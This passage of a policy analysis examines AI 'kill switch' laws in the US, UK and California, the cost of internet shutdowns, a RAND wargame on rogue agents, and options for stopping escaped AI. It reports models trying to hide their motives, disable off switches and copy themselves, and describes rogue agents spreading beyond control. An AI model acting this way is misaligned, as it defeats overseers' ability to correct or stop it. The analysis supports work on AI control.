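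The law's drafters will have to decide how to treat open weights. Requiring every large developer to prove that it can shut its model down would in effect ban publishing the weights, because no developer could meet the requirement after doing so. The 2024 bill avoided this by requiring a shutdown only of copies under the developer's control. Federal law could limit what California does. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would as introduced have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand.

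### Britain's refusal

In early September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused within days, and the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use or build it.

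Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal in mid-September. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (Monitor, 2026), a Slovenian article, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathised with the refusal because a switch in one country can't work without the companies and infrastructure behind the model. The government had not acted by December. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the business secretary's warning that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

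The argument is much stronger for Britain than for the United States. American companies run many of the leading closed models, so an American order can reach users everywhere, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic did. An American order does not have that reach over open-weight models, so for those the argument is as strong for the United States as it is for Britain.

| Power or proposal | Whom it binds | What officials could order | Open-weight model on a private machine |
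|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706 (in force) | Owners of radio and wire facilities | Closure or government control | Loses its connection, keeps running |
| US emergency economic powers (in force) | Banks, issuers and anyone else under US law | Blocking of payments and property with a foreign interest | Not affected |
| UK Communications Act (in force) | Network and service providers | Suspension or restriction of service | Loses its connection, keeps running |
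| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Large companies that offer costly AI systems | Slowdown, suspension or shutdown | Not affected |
| California recommendations (no law yet) | AI developers | Immediate shutdown | Not affected unless the law restricts publishing |
| UK emergency power (refused) | AI systems in Britain | Shutdown as a last resort | Probably not affected |

### The danger of political abuse

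Egypt and Iran cut off their citizens' internet access to suppress protests, and a rogue AI would give such governments a new excuse. The evidence would be technical and probably secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell a real emergency from an invented one. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) raised the same fear about Lieu and Moran's bill in the United States.

An order under the bill would be much narrower than a network shutdown, because it would stop one company's AI system and leave phones working. The order would have to be proportionate, and the department would have to report it to Congress. Lieu argues that having no law is worse, because in June officials had to improvise with an export rule that left no option short of a worldwide shutdown.

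The checks on the department are weak. It must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but both work for the same president. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department has five days to answer. If it doesn't answer, the request is denied. The order stays in force throughout, so a company could lose a week of business before learning the outcome. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no expiry date for the order. The bill also defines an incident loosely enough to include any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe a fairly ordinary malfunction.

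Better rules may not be enough. India requires a senior official to approve each internet shutdown and a committee to review it, and in 2020 its Supreme Court ruled that the authorities must publish their orders and may not suspend access indefinitely. The authorities have since ordered hundreds more shutdowns, often without publishing the orders. An automatic expiry date, like the one in Britain's emergency law, seems safer than a review that depends on officials' cooperation.

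### Orders to companies that do not control the copies

The other main objection is that a shutdown order may go to someone who can't carry it out. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the bill would still depend on private companies cooperating. Semafor adds that models have already tried to hide their motives, disable their off switch and copy themselves elsewhere. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that escapes without its operator's knowledge may require several broader interventions at once and more coordination between the parties.

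Supporters can fairly reply that an order to the developer is most useful before a system has spread, when the developer still controls every copy. Speed is therefore essential, but the proposals are slow. The federal bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, almost four times as long as OpenAI's models were loose in July. California's panel wants to cut the state's 15-day limit to 48 hours. OpenAI can act faster internally. Goryachev reports that the company told members of Congress its staff have 30 minutes to check whether a safety alert is real.

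Lawmakers could close part of the gap by letting officials issue orders to hosting companies as well as developers. Such orders could stop an agent that runs open weights on a rented server, provided someone could tell the host which customer to cut off, but they would not affect models on home computers. A government could make it a crime to possess certain weights, but it would still have to find the people who had them.

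## Collateral damage weighed against effect

An official with the legal power to order a cutoff still has to judge whether it would prevent more harm than it causes. Most estimates of the harm caused come from studies of internet shutdowns, and they vary enormously.

### How economists estimate the cost of a shutdown

The simplest method multiplies a country's daily output by the share that comes from its digital economy:

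loss per day = GDP ÷ 365 × digital share.

*The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) estimates that a day offline costs Iran about $41 million if the digital economy accounts for 4% of the country's daily output of about $1.02 billion.

The formula assumes that all digital business stops and all other business continues as usual. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, tried to include the effect on other businesses. An older study had estimated that each internet job supports another 1.54 jobs elsewhere, so West added 1.54 times the direct loss. This probably overstates the cost of a short shutdown, because a café near a software company doesn't close on the first day. But West also left out lost tax revenue, lower productivity and the loss of investors' confidence, which would raise the estimate.

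NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* automates West's method and a similar one from CIPESA. NetBlocks describes the results as rough estimates. The tool's latest listed data update, from November 2021, uses figures for 2020. For the largest economies, the tool raises the digital share by 10% for each year since the original study. After five years, this raises the estimated cost of a shutdown by 61%, whether or not the digital economy grew that much.

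Shutdowns can also distort later estimates of their cost. Iran's digital share fell from 4.72% to about 4%, and Factnameh suspects that repeated shutdowns were one reason. If so, the formula would make the next shutdown look 15% cheaper partly because earlier ones had already destroyed some of the businesses it counts.

The Internet Society helped launch the tool, according to NetBlocks (2018), but later developed a different model called NetLoss. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, explain that it uses data on past shutdowns instead of assuming that a fixed share of the economy stops. The model first uses riots, elections and earlier shutdowns to predict when shutdowns happen and how long they last. It then compares those predictions with economic output across 92 countries. Internet Society (2025) gives the resulting formula:

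loss = coefficient × 100 × GDP ÷ 365 × days × type share.

The coefficient is the estimated effect of a day's shutdown, and the type share is the proportion of that year's shutdowns of the same type. In the Internet Society's example, a ten-day shutdown in India costs $83 million, or 0.03% of what the country produces in ten days.

That seems far too low for cutting off a whole country. The Internet Society's *NetLoss Calculator* warns that the model doesn't distinguish national shutdowns from regional ones, and an average that includes many small shutdowns will understate the cost of a big one. It is also unclear why the type share should affect the cost of a particular shutdown. Tagat and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and can't show that shutdowns caused the losses. When they accounted for Covid-19 infections, the effect on output was no longer statistically significant.

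The methods give very different estimates even for the same country. For one day without the internet in India, the NetBlocks tool gave a loss of $1.43 billion, 21 times the $68 million that Tagat and colleagues estimated. Yet a table in their article puts India's loss at $8 billion a day. The table adjusts for local prices, but that could explain only a small part of the gap between their two figures.

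### A week without the internet in the United States

The United States has never had a national internet shutdown, so any estimate of what one would cost is speculative. Assuming output of $30 trillion a year, the country produces about $82 billion a day. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Digital Economy* puts the digital economy at 10% of output in 2022, the latest year with an official figure. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2026) cites an advertising-industry study that used a wider definition and put the share at 18% in 2024.

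A week offline would cost $58 billion directly using the official share, or $146 billion with West's multiplier. Using the wider definition, these figures would rise to $104 billion and $263 billion. The NetLoss formula, with the values from the Indian example, gives $170 million. The highest estimate is about 1,500 times the lowest.

The digital-share estimates may be too high, because people would make some of the missed purchases later and many would still pay their broadband bills. They may also be too low, because hospitals, airlines and factories depend on the internet but mostly don't count as part of the digital economy. The daily cost would probably rise over time as businesses ran out of stock and cash. A reasonable guess for the first week is $50–250 billion, but the true figure could easily lie outside that range. None of these estimates includes deaths, fear or lost freedom.

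### How one outage causes others

Electricity, networks and payments depend on one another, so cutting one can disrupt the others. During the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, phone service failed where the masts' batteries ran out. A card payment normally needs a powered terminal, a connection from the shop, and working computers at the payment company and the bank. Some terminals can approve small purchases offline, but the shop may not be paid if the card later turns out to be invalid.

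A network failure can stop payments almost immediately. In July 2022, a faulty update at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers disconnected more than 12 million customers. It also disrupted Interac, the country's main debit system, so people who used other phone companies had trouble paying too.

Power grids need communications most when they restart. Operators begin with a few power stations, often hydroelectric, that can start without outside electricity. Each station supplies a small group of customers, and operators balance supply and demand before adding more. They then connect these areas into one grid. Control rooms have to stay in contact with power stations and substations throughout, usually over private links with backup batteries. An internet shutdown wouldn't necessarily prevent a restart, but a blackout that outlasted those batteries could make restarting much harder.

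Restoring a service usually takes longer than cutting it. Spain's grid collapsed within seconds in 2025 but took about 15 hours to restore. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. Engineers' usual repair tools relied on the same network, so staff had to go to the data centres in person. The outage lasted about six hours, and engineers restored services gradually because a sudden jump in power use could have caused new failures.

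Egypt's providers, by contrast, restored most routes in under half an hour in 2011, because their equipment still had power.

### Harm to the people responding

A cutoff also disrupts the people trying to stop the AI system. During the Rogers outage, the company's engineers relied on its own phone network and had to get SIM cards from competitors to talk to one another. In an AI emergency, a national network shutdown could cut the government off from the AI developers, cloud companies and utilities whose help it needs.

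Defenders would also have trouble distributing software patches, which fix the security flaws that an agent might exploit. Suppose that 5% of the remaining vulnerable computers normally install a particular patch each day. Over ten days, about 40% of them would install it. If a shutdown prevented this, those computers would still be vulnerable, and reconnecting them all at once would give any surviving agent many more targets.

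Cutting internet access would also deprive defenders of AI tools, since many of the best models are available only online. The best open models for computer security are about half a year behind. A rogue agent with its own copy of the weights would keep its full capability during the cut, although it could reach fewer targets. Defenders who had prepared could run a strong open model on their own servers, but everyone else would have to use a model small enough for a laptop or work without one.

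### RAND's wargame on rogue AI agents

RAND used a wargame to test how officials might approach such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which a total of 50 participants played senior officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts.

The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

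Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for military action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw no way to do both, so they considered it essential to identify the attacker quickly. A few measures seemed sensible either way, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences for critical infrastructure.

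In every run, participants doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines and control systems on a wide scale. They wanted to know which ones to disconnect and what the side effects would be. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications, so responders would need a separate, trusted system. They also wanted AI tools for defence and backups for essential services.

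The wargame is better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work, because the organisers decided how far the agents had spread and nobody tested whether a particular cutoff could contain them. But the uncertainty about who was to blame seems realistic, and it would make a broad cutoff especially risky. If the United States shut down its internet for the week it took to identify the attacker, it might lose $50–250 billion before learning whether the shutdown was the right response.

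### Five cutoffs compared

The ratings below are judgments based on past cutoffs and on how each kind of AI system works. They assume that the payment freeze targets one agent's wallet or account, and that responders disconnect the data centre from network and power.

| Cutoff | Cloud-served use | Autonomous agents | Offline models | Harm to others | Speed and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
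| Payment freeze | Slight effect | Strong but delayed, if self-funded | No effect | Low | Hours to days, easy to lift |
| Disconnected data centre | Slight effect | Strong, unless copies exist elsewhere | No effect | Moderate | Minutes to days, hours to restore |
| National internet cut | Strong effect | Partial effect | Slight effect | Very high | Minutes to a day, up to weeks to restore |
| Regional power cut | Strong effect in the region | Partial effect | Partial effect | Very high, including deaths | Minutes, hours to days to restore |
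| Global internet shutdown | Very strong if it works | Partial effect | Slight effect | Extreme | Probably too slow, perhaps weeks to restore |

A payment freeze barely affects the use of a model hosted in the cloud, because other customers can still pay. An agent that pays for its own servers can keep running until its prepaid time runs out, and longer if a human sponsor pays for it. A freeze doesn't affect a model running offline, which doesn't depend on the blocked payments. Most of the harm falls on the account's owner, who may be innocent. A stablecoin issuer can lift a freeze as easily as it imposes one, though Tether has released few of the addresses it has blacklisted.

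Disconnecting a data centre has little effect on overall use of cloud-hosted AI, because large providers can usually move requests to other sites. It immediately stops any AI agent running there, but not copies the agent has already made elsewhere or models on home computers. The site's other customers also lose their servers, which could be serious if one of them is a hospital. A cooperative operator can disconnect the site within minutes, while a court order may take days. Restarting thousands of servers afterwards could take hours.

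A national internet cut would halt about three quarters of cloud-served use, based on illustrative values in the formula for the share of use halted. The cut would separate an agent's copies inside the country from those abroad, but copies on exempted networks could stay online. Most people who run AI offline would lose only web searches and new downloads. In a country as connected as the United States, the economic harm could reach hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks. Providers can cut access within minutes, but many Iranians have waited weeks for full access to return.

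A regional power cut stops most people in the area from using hosted AI once their phones lose service. It also stops agents and offline models on ordinary desktops, but offline models keep running on charged laptops, and data centres may run on generators for days. The cut can kill people, as the blackouts in Texas and Iberia did. Utilities can cut the power in minutes, but a damaged or collapsed grid may take a day or more to recover.

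A global internet shutdown, if anyone could carry it out, would end most remote use of hosted models. Offline models would keep running, every copy of an agent would remain on its host machine, and some copies might still communicate by satellite or private fibre. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so scaling up the US estimate gives a rough global cost of $200 billion to $1 trillion in the first week. Getting enough companies and governments to cooperate would probably take too long, and they would then have to coordinate restoring the internet without using it.

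In purely financial terms, a cutoff is worthwhile if

chance the threat is real > cost of the cutoff ÷ (expected damage × share prevented).

Suppose officials fear $1 trillion of damage, and a week-long US internet shutdown would cost $150 billion. If the shutdown would prevent half the damage, it would be worth the cost only if officials were at least 30% sure that the threat was real. If it would prevent only a tenth, it would not be worth the cost even if they were certain.

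Disconnecting a data centre costs much less. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 80,000 high-end chips, which would rent for $27 million a week at $2 per chip-hour. Even if customers lost another ten times that amount, the total would be about $300 million. If disconnecting the site would prevent half of the same $1 trillion in damage, a 0.06% chance that the threat was real would be enough to justify it. This supports the wargame participants' view that isolating suspicious data centres makes sense before anyone has identified the attacker. The hard part is finding the right data centre in time to prevent that much damage.

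### Whether preparation changes the balance

A country can reduce the harm from a national internet cutoff by preparing hospitals, payment systems and emergency services to run without the global internet, as many services on Iran's domestic network can.

Services that work in isolation can also help the AI agent. In the example above, they might halve the cost of a US shutdown to $75 billion, so officials would need to be only 15% sure of the threat. But if they also let the agent keep operating, so that the shutdown prevented a quarter of the damage instead of half, the threshold would return to 30%. Isolated services therefore improve the balance only if they help people more than they help the agent. They would be safer if each service accepted connections only from the computers it needed, and if operators checked those computers before a crisis.

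Making shutdowns less costly also makes it easier for a government to prolong them, as Iran's did in 2026.

Planning narrow cuts carries less of this risk. Governments and companies could agree in advance who can disconnect a particular data centre, server or customer, and how to reach that person when ordinary phones fail. Some wargame participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines, though participants in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. Attackers could target a switch that works remotely.

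Better identification would make narrow cuts more accurate. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, would have the US standards agency develop guidelines for controlling AI agents. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) quotes one of its backers, Representative Josh Gottheimer, complaining that nobody can verify who built the agents now running on networks. McEachran also reports that organisations need plans for losing their AI tools in a shutdown. Defenders' plans could include local copies of a capable model, recent patches, and contact details on paper.

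Rehearsals would help too. Disconnecting one data centre for an hour, with warning, would show whether its operator can do it, which services fail and how long they take to return. It would also let economists directly measure some of the costs they now have to guess. A rehearsal on a whole city would teach them more, but it could endanger people who depend on services that nobody thought to protect.
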